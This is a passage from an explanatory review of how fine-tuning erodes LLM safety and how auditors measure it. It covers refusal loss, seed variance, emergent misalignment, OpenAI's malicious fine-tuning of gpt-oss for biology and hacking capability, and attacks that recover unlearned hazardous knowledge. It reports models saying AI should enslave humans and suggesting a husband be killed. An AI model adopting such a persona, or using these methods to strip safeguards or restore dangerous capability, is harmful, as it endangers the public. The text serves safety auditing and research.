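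Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that fine-tuning weakens safety training more when the safety data resembles the fine-tuning data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did their own safety training on copies of Llama-2-7B. Each copy was trained on 5,000 safety examples that were very similar to the later task, dissimilar to it, or random. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, harm rates were 44.7% for the similar set, 41.3% for the random set and 39.7% for the dissimilar set.

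The order fits the hypothesis, but a 5-point gap is no larger than the typical difference between two random seeds in the study of 138 models. With 1,000 safety examples, the order no longer held, and the random set did worst. The 10.33-point reduction that the paper highlights matches Alpaca runs in which the researchers also mixed safety examples into the later training. Similarity may matter, but this is weak evidence that it is the main cause.

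When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the model may have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but no longer refuse the harmful ones. Qi and colleagues suggested the first, forgetting, as a possible cause. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* tests this explanation with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers trained probes on each released model, froze them and applied them to its fine-tuned versions.

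At the end of the user's request, the frozen probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Slightly later, at the last token before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. These results are strong evidence against the explanation that the models forgot how to recognize harmful requests. The evidence is less clear for requests from other sources, where the gap at the end of the request fell to 84% of its original size. A probe can also show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

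Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because refusals return easily. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%, and ten are too few to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful. The researchers also copied the internal state at the last layer from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the tendency to refuse. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because so little computation follows the last layer that copying the state there is close to copying the answer.

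These explanations are partly compatible, because risk scores and similarity concern which data do damage, while the probes show what the damage is. They imply different results when a developer leaves out the risky examples. If those examples cause most of the loss, the rest should be fairly safe. Guo and colleagues tested this with two older ranking methods. The 100 Alpaca examples ranked safest still took Llama to 53% with one method and 67% with the other, compared with 76% for random examples. They conclude that ordinary drift during training is enough to disrupt refusals.

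But in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, neither of the older methods ranked examples reliably. Fine-tuning on their own lowest-risk groups left the same Llama model at between 0.4% and 14%. They used LoRA, which is milder at small scales, for these runs, so the disagreement could come from the training method or the ranking. Full fine-tuning on their lowest-risk examples with Guo and colleagues' settings would help show which.

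Wang, Hu and colleagues also predict that damage grows with the model's initial tendency to refuse the training examples. They built four datasets with identical answers but different instructions, which the released model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. Harm scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. But a high initial refusal rate did not always lead to much harm. Two other datasets, with refusal rates of 91% and 94%, led to harmful compliance rates of 69% and 5%. The researchers think the second dataset let the model learn a narrow exception instead of a general habit of answering. Each result comes from one training run.

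This mechanism probably explains few accidental losses, since models seldom refuse ordinary instructions. Llama refused only 2% of a set of Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had identified as damaging. The risk might be higher for a firm whose work sounds dangerous, such as a pest-control company or a security consultancy.

### How much a single run can show

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, 4 of the 40 model-dataset pairs had seeds on both sides of the 10-point threshold, so an auditor who trained only once could have reported either result for those pairs.

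Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and saved the model after each of five passes over the data. Further runs brought the total to 150 saved models. They sent each one the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal test with 44 categories of risk.

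Fine-tuning increased harmful compliance in every case, but the amount varied. After four passes over Dolly, Llama scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random seed. Scores also changed when the researchers tested a single model repeatedly, because the software picks each word partly at random. Fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral.

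Both models are small, and the paper describes them as instruction-tuned but links to their base versions. If the researchers used the base versions, part of the rise in harm came from learning to answer questions at all. The spread between seeds is still informative.

In the further runs, training Llama on its own answers to the same questions, instead of the datasets' answers, did far less damage. The content or format of the new answers therefore seems to matter more than further training itself.

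The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the fine-tuned model was safer than the original. They suspect that OpenAI adds protections during or after training.

The number of fine-tuning runs an audit needs depends on the question. A firm that has already trained the model it will deploy should test that exact model, and would learn little from repeating the training with other seeds. Repeated training is necessary to support a general claim, such as that a model stays safe after fine-tuning on medical questions or stays safer than a rival.

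The following example is illustrative and uses invented figures. A released model complies with 12% of 440 harmful requests at temperature 0. An auditor trains five copies on the same data with different seeds, and they comply with 24%, 31%, 27%, 38% and 30%. The mean is 30% and the standard deviation *s* is 5.2 points. With *n* runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$
\bar h\ \pm\ t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\;=\;30\ \pm\ 2.78\times\frac{5.2}{\sqrt5}\;=\;30\pm6.5
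$$

where *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of runs falls. Compliance has therefore risen by 18 points, with an interval from 11.5 to 24.5.

An auditor who trained only the first copy, and allowed only for the limited number of requests, would have reported 24% give or take 4. Someone with only the fourth copy would have reported 38% give or take 4.5. Those intervals don't overlap, even though the recipe was the same. With the same spread between seeds, more runs would narrow the interval like this:

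| Training runs | 95% interval for one model's mean | 95% interval for the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±13.0 points | ±11.9 points |
| 5 | ±6.5 points | ±7.6 points |
| 10 | ±3.8 points | ±4.9 points |

Five runs are a reasonable minimum for showing a large loss. Comparing two similar models, or judging a result close to a pass mark, takes ten or more. The intervals cover only the randomness of training, so a claim about requests outside the list of 440 needs a slightly wider interval, about ±7 points with five runs. If users will run the model at a temperature above 0, the auditor should also collect several answers to each request. The auditor should report the worst run along with the mean, because a developer who trains only once might get a result that bad.

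### Narrow training and emergent misalignment

Refusal tests use dangerous requests, so they can miss fine-tuned models that give harmful answers to harmless questions. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in unrelated areas.

The researchers who discovered the effect in 2025 trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) restates that experiment and adds new ones. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These answers included a claim that AI should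 enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of their husband have him killed. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

Three controls help to show what causes this. Models did not develop the problem when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself. Models in the third control, which were trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but did not show the same broad misconduct. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so an auditor who measured only refusals could have passed them.

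Insecure code is one of many kinds of training data that can cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports significant misalignment after training on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for a firm that relies on people to spot bad training data. Betley and colleagues also found misalignment after training on lists of numbers that a model had produced when instructed to be evil, although the training data did not include those instructions.

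Almost all of these datasets are synthetic, and it is less clear how often the effect arises by accident. Betley and colleagues note that training on incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the models were often incoherent too, so they may have been damaged more than misaligned.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model that had never had safety training. Others think that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona the model already contains, or that the training process favours broad changes over narrow ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates whether similarities inside the original model can explain why the misalignment spreads.

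The format of the test questions also affects how often misbehavior appears. The number-trained models misbehaved most when the questions imitated the format of their training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave a model that behaves well on the usual questions but may still misbehave when the context resembles its training. In GPT-4o, code templates produced the most misconduct. An auditor should therefore ask the same unrelated questions both plainly and in the format of the training data.

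Most studies still use a very small set of questions, often the original eight, and report a single rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a broader test called EMERGE, with 3,202 items on eight behaviours:

- abusive content
- hostility to humans
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
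- discrimination
- false statements of fact
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear

They applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets. For each dataset, they removed test items from the same subject area, so that a model trained on insecure code was not scored on requests about malware. They compared each model with the same model before training, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which suggests that the bad answers, rather than the extra training, caused the change. Separate scores for ability and coherence helped them tell a misaligned model from a broken one.

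Models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions had very different problems. An auditor who reported only that rate would not know whether a model had become more deceptive or more willing to help with weapons, and a firm might need to respond to those differently. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between individual profiles may come from the random seed.

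## Fine-tuning to estimate the most dangerous version of a model

A model that has lost its refusals will respond to dangerous requests, but its knowledge and skills still limit how much it can help. Someone with the weights can also train it to do the dangerous work better, for instance by rewarding it for solving hacking exercises. An audit that only removes refusals will miss whatever this training adds. When Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, they required only that a modified model keep most of its general ability. An auditor estimating the worst case instead tries to raise the model's ability in a dangerous field as far as possible.

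OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The fullest published example is its test of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model both to stop refusing requests and to be more capable in a chosen field. They point out that an attacker may not need harmful data to add capability, since ordinary training in science or computer security builds many of the same skills.

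The researchers covered biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was well below the level of concern and they didn't expect modest further training to change that.

### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. This attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning software it uses for its own reasoning models, which is probably better than what most attackers have.

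*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should specify the adversary before they test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. The profile has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description of the adversary is fairly clear about technical skill, infrastructure and money, but sets no time limit. An attacker with a year could collect much more specialist data than one with a month.

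The assumptions also exclude some plausible cases. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Such a firm might have more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined and, without intending harm, release a more dangerous model.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on severe risks. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice can't do seven-figure training runs, but as Tse and colleagues warn, a skilled team can modify a model once and publish it for everyone else. How capable a model novices might get therefore depends on what a skilled attacker can do.

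Wallace and colleagues assessed both absolute risk, which is how much harm people could do with the model, and marginal risk, which is how much its release adds to the harm they could already do with existing tools. A model can have high absolute risk but low marginal risk if equally dangerous models are already public.

### How OpenAI trained the modified models

To remove refusals, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and after some adjustment of the settings it kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This result was unsurprising, because attackers had already removed refusals cheaply from many open models. It was mainly useful for measuring what the model could do when it did not refuse.

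For biology, the researchers trained the model with a web browser on tasks from public and internal collections. It learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading the results. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers added exercises in that skill. They also kept training the model not to refuse requests.

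For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or decode a protected file to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The model worked on an isolated computer with standard security-testing tools and a browser. The researchers rewarded it for solving high-school and university-level challenges, as well as some with no assigned level.

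They also tried several alternatives to reinforcement learning in cybersecurity. They trained the model to imitate successful solutions by a stronger OpenAI model, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of the alternatives raised scores by more than four percentage points.

### Blocking leaked answers

A model with a browser could pass a well-known hacking challenge by finding a published solution, which would not show that it can hack. To prevent this, the researchers had o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, search several times for websites with solutions or source code for each challenge. They blocked every site it found, as well as any page containing the correct flag or, in most cases, the challenge's name. They saw no cases of the model using its browser to cheat.

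OpenAI took similar care in biology. According to its model card for gpt-oss, a classifier searched the browsing records for signs of cheating, and staff checked every record it flagged.

Blocking websites can't remove solutions that the model saw in pre-training. The hacking challenges came from public competitions, so gpt-oss may have seen some of their solutions. That would inflate its scores, which is tolerable in a worst-case test meant to rule out dangerous capability. It is a bigger problem when comparing models, since some may have seen more solutions than others.

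The researchers never trained the model on the professional-level challenges, which they saved for the final evaluation. They decided when to stop training by using Cybench, a separate public set, after removing challenges that overlapped with their other sets. They therefore did not choose the final model by its performance on the professional challenges.

In biology, the best protection against leaks was a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then described errors for the model to diagnose. The final set had 52 protocols with three questions each. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol to provide a human baseline.

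### Biology results

The fine-tuned model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. OpenAI ran four main tests and compared the model with human experts and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
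| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 80% | below | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | below | clearly above |

Some baselines are harder to beat than others. The 80% figure for practical knowledge comes from taking the experts' most common answer. A single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and all the models beat that.

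Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on practical knowledge and below it on the other three tests. In OpenAI's model card, however, o3 scored highest on practical knowledge. The paper used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so its figures differ slightly from the card's. A one-point lead is weak evidence that either model is better.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included longer design tasks and manual testing, SecureBio found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave less thorough answers.

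A lead of 3 to 5 points is small for tests of this size. One of the four has 101 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 5 points. Averaging the four tests reduces this noise, but OpenAI had doubts about the browsing software used with DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a browser for this kind of work, while the testers gave DeepSeek R1 no such training. Part of the lead may therefore reflect how well each model was set up to search.

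### Cybersecurity results

Training made much less difference to hacking ability. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3.

OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must find weaknesses and combine them to reach a goal. Every model scored 0% without hints, even though OpenAI rated four of the five ranges as easy. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that none did.

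An attacker can also try repeatedly until something works. OpenAI's usual measure for the challenges, pass@12, is the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. To estimate what more attempts would achieve, the researchers fitted this curve:

$$
\text{pass@}k = 100\cdot\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)
$$

Here *k* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much repeated attempts have in common. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but at lower values they tend to fail for the same reasons, so each new attempt adds less. With an invented *p* of 10%, a model would need about 13 attempts to reach 75% if they were independent, and about 173 if α were 0.5.

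For the professional challenges, the fitted curve predicted that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced attacker might manage this while searching open-source code for flaws in private, but that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The estimate is rough because OpenAI's standard procedure used only 16 attempts per challenge. Still, it shows that a low score on a single attempt doesn't rule out success by an attacker who keeps trying.

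### Why the browser helped in biology but not in hacking

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and giving the model access to a browser. The released model refused requests in some biology tests, so it scored 0 on the long written answers even though it had much of the relevant knowledge. Many questions depended on specific facts that a model might not remember but could look up.

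The original model never refused the cybersecurity test challenges, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, because even after training with it, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%. Most failures occurred because the model waited on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, abandoned promising approaches or guessed when it should have kept working. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of this kind, which may explain why a few hundred more challenges made little difference.

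The 4% figure applies to these puzzles and may be too low for real attacks. The researchers had blocked the most useful pages, whereas real attackers often target widely used software that has public manuals, source code and reports of known flaws. A model with better general skills might also make more use of what it finds. An auditor would need to test browsing on more realistic tasks before concluding that it is unimportant in cybersecurity.

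The biology results show why an auditor sometimes has to test fine-tuning and retrieval together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a released model refuses every question in a test and scores 0% with or without a browser. After fine-tuning removes its refusals, it scores 30% without the browser and 45% with it. An auditor who only adds a browser to the released model will find no effect, and one who only fine-tunes the model will report 30%. To find the worst case of 45%, the auditor has to test the combination, and to learn where the increase came from, compare it with the other three conditions.

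### Whether the marginal risk was small

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

A simple formula helps to show what this conclusion requires. Let *C*\*(*M*) be the capability of a model *M* after the best malicious fine-tuning that the assumed attacker could do, and let *E* be the set of open-weight models already available. The capability that a release adds is then

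$$
G(M)=\max\left(0,\ C^{*}(M)-\max_{j\in E} C^{*}(j)\right)
$$

This measures added capability, which is only one part of marginal risk. A model that is no more capable than competing models can still add risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not account for such factors.

OpenAI estimated *C*\* for gpt-oss but didn't give rival models the same training, so it underestimated their *C*\*. The researchers admit this and say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. They also argue that the differences in set-up mostly favoured gpt-oss, so a rival model that still beat it was probably more capable.

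That is a good reply on marginal risk, because giving the rivals more training would raise their scores and shrink any lead gpt-oss had. To approximate a rival with better tools, OpenAI also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently based on DeepSeek R1. It then compared the released gpt-oss without browsing to the other open models, and found that on most biology tests at least one of them already scored about as well.

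The reply is less helpful for judging absolute risk. If the worst versions of rival models are more dangerous than their scores suggest, gpt-oss adds less to the total risk, but that total is higher than anyone has measured.

Other weaknesses could make *C*\* too low for gpt-oss itself. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete. For example, it included many cryptography challenges but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers had found that dividing work between several cooperating agents can improve results. They also tested mostly harmless tasks that stand in for difficult steps in an attack, and scores on these may not predict success at the attack itself.

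OpenAI had removed some hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, from the pre-training data, and the researchers did not train this knowledge back into the model, as an attacker might try to do. Wallace and colleagues accept that doing so could produce further gains, but they have some evidence against an easy improvement. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After OpenAI removed the refusals of both models, they did about equally well on biology tests.

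This suggests that adding more general biology data wouldn't help an attacker much. It is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents, which are a small and specialised part of the subject. Halving a collection may leave most of its facts somewhere in the data, whereas a filter may remove the only documents that contain a particular fact. To measure what an attacker could gain from the missing material, OpenAI would have had to train the model on it and repeat the tests.

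The comparison also depended on timing. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during OpenAI's assessment, and SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1, finding gpt-oss modestly ahead. OpenAI then tested the newer models and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Its conclusion about marginal risk became stronger because other developers had released more capable models, although gpt-oss was no safer than before.

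If every developer reasons this way, a series of small increases can add up. If each new model scores 4 points higher than the best one already public, every release looks minor, but ten of them raise the available capability by 40 points. Zhang also argues that a marginal comparison only makes sense if people agree on the baseline, and they often don't.

OpenAI answers that developers should also consider absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach the High level without any single release making a clear jump, and they cite the model's absolute capability as a reason to think the risk is small. Tse and colleagues make a similar point and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. These answers are sensible, but they make the case for releasing gpt-oss depend heavily on OpenAI's judgement that even the fine-tuned model was below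 High.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI limited them to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of them, but METR lists 8 as implemented in its table. The difference probably comes from a recommendation about risk thresholds that OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partly addressed.

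METR had marked six recommendations as urgent and judged that OpenAI implemented five:

- check the reliability of ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance
- add training data that resembles the ProtocolQA tasks
- show how scores change with more computation at the time of answering
- state the assumptions about the attacker's computing power, skill and data
- separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability

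These changes made the test stronger and easier to interpret. OpenAI was less willing to add evaluations, and by METR's count implemented only two of six recommendations for them.

The sixth urgent recommendation was for OpenAI to publish and justify clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it uses a "holistic process" to decide, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

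This gap matters because the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 may not have been far below High. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. o3 also fell short of experts on the new TroubleshootingBench. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how far below High the fine-tuned model was, or whether a few more points on one test would have changed the decision. If OpenAI did fix its thresholds in advance, publishing them would show that it had not adjusted them to suit the result.

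METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says that this did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had METR remove from its discussion of the thresholds a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, because OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. One of the urgent recommendations it rejected was to remove ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because no other test measured the same skill. It also declined to repeat every evaluation with a method that generates several answers and selects the best, because it expected little improvement.

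OpenAI also rejected the reviewers' proposal to estimate how much open models could help people who also use closed ones. Someone might get most of their help from a stronger closed model and turn to an open one only for the requests that the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test tasks, so the comparison would show little. That is a reasonable objection to using those tests, but it leaves the combined risk unmeasured.

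### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

Few later releases have had a published test of this kind, and Casper and colleagues knew of none among frontier models by March 2026.

The closest later example is Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, followed two weeks later by the smaller Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The modified models remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

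This is a useful test of what happens when someone removes the refusals, but it covers only half of what OpenAI did. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes using "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate latent capability, or capability the model already has, but describes no training to make the models better at biology or hacking. The company gives its overall conclusion without publishing scores for those variants, so outsiders can't check how close the comparison was. The company also relies mainly on marginal risk, so its conclusion is open to the same objection about small increases.

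Z.AI took a different approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving selected security partners access in controlled settings before it published the weights. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, present this as an example of staged release, but they do not mention malicious fine-tuning when describing it. In their framework, published in November 2026, they say developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights.

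The models in OpenAI's 2025 comparison are now out of date. OpenAI used o3 as an example of a model below High, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A new open model could therefore do far better than the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any malicious training.

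The change is easiest to see in cybersecurity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym in Z.AI's tests, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known security flaws. Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, completed an attack on a simulated network, though TechInformed points out that the network had a route built in for the attacker and no defenders. Kimi K3 failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average.

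These tests differ from OpenAI's cyber ranges, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But given these scores, a newer open-weight model might gain more from cyber training than gpt-oss did. Wallace and colleagues blamed most of gpt-oss's failures on poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools. Specialised training might have a larger effect on a model that already has those skills, and so might browsing.

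## Testing whether removed knowledge returns and whether defences hold

Fine-tuning removes refusals so easily that some developers have looked for protections that might survive it. One approach is to ensure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. Another leaves the knowledge in place and adds safety training intended to make the refusals harder to remove through later harmful training. Developers of both kinds of defence make claims about how much tampering a model can withstand, and an auditor can test those claims by fine-tuning the model.

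### Absent or only suppressed

Unlearning is training intended to remove chosen knowledge from a model. Developers use it because leaving the material out of the training data would mean repeating pre-training. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted text so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text and is designed to preserve it on all other text.

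Afterwards the model may do no better than guessing on questions about the subject. The knowledge may have gone, or the weights may still contain it in a form that the model no longer uses. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with an example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the training text had said so. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

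$$
I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0
$$

where θ is the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning process, *Y* is the correct answer, and *I* is mutual information, which is zero when the weights give no help at all in predicting the answer.

Nobody can compute this for a model with billions of weights, so auditors use fine-tuning as a stand-in. A little training should quickly restore knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed, but it can't restore knowledge that is missing.

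Fine-tuning a model to test whether removed knowledge returns may teach it that knowledge afresh. A model that answers biology questions after training on biology papers may have learned the answers from the papers. Counting the training steps doesn't rule this out, because nobody knows in advance how few steps would be too few to learn from. Auditors have addressed this problem by testing on held-out facts, by training on unrelated text, and by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

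Deeb and Roger divided each of their datasets into five groups of 157 questions and applied unlearning to all five, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that were as independent as possible, such as the dates of unrelated events, so that learning the 628 facts in four groups would not help with the fifth. For knowledge from pre-training, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for gradient ascent, RMU and training on wrong answers.

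The 88% slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing earns marks on a multiple-choice test. If the original model scores 70% with four options, 88% of that is about 62%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 45 and 37 points, so the recovery is about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

To test a model that never had the knowledge, the researchers invented people with random birthdays. A model that had never seen these birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out group after retraining on the others, so the retraining leaked very little about the held-out birthdays. The researchers also built a model in which the knowledge was certainly present. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and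 retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

The method can still miss suppressed knowledge if unlearning blocked each fact in a different part of the model, because unblocking some facts would not release the others. It also works only for separate facts, since nobody can divide a skill such as programming into independent questions. The results also depend on how the model learned the facts. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them by gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, which is close to guessing. Tests on facts added by fine-tuning may therefore make unlearning seem more durable than it would be for knowledge from pre-training.

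Training on unrelated text answers the objection most directly, because the text contains nothing about the subject. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that this training almost completely restored the earlier performance of models treated with the unlearning methods RMU and LLMU. If performance had not recovered, the result would have been harder to interpret, since unrelated text may be too weak to undo some forms of suppression.

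### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison of unlearning methods by attacking 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied eight methods, saved the model at eight stages of each, and added a version that Tamirisa and colleagues had already published. The unlearning targeted WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in weapons work.

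They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, using either automated search or human-written prompts. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two altered its internal activity, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it: LoRA on ordinary text, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

To compare the methods before any attack, the researchers computed an unlearning score:

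$$
S(M')=\frac{\big[K(M)-K(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{K(M)-K_{\text{chance}}}
$$

*M* is the original model and *M′* the unlearned one. *K* is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and *K*<sub>chance</sub> is the 0.25 expected from guessing. *U* measures general usefulness, with half its weight on MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval, two multiple-choice tests. The overall score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that guesses on hazardous biology but is otherwise unchanged.

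Representation rerouting, which pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text away from its usual pattern, did best. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 0.70 to 0.26. Usefulness was 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.6525 before and 0.25 × 0.61 + 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.6425 after, so

$$
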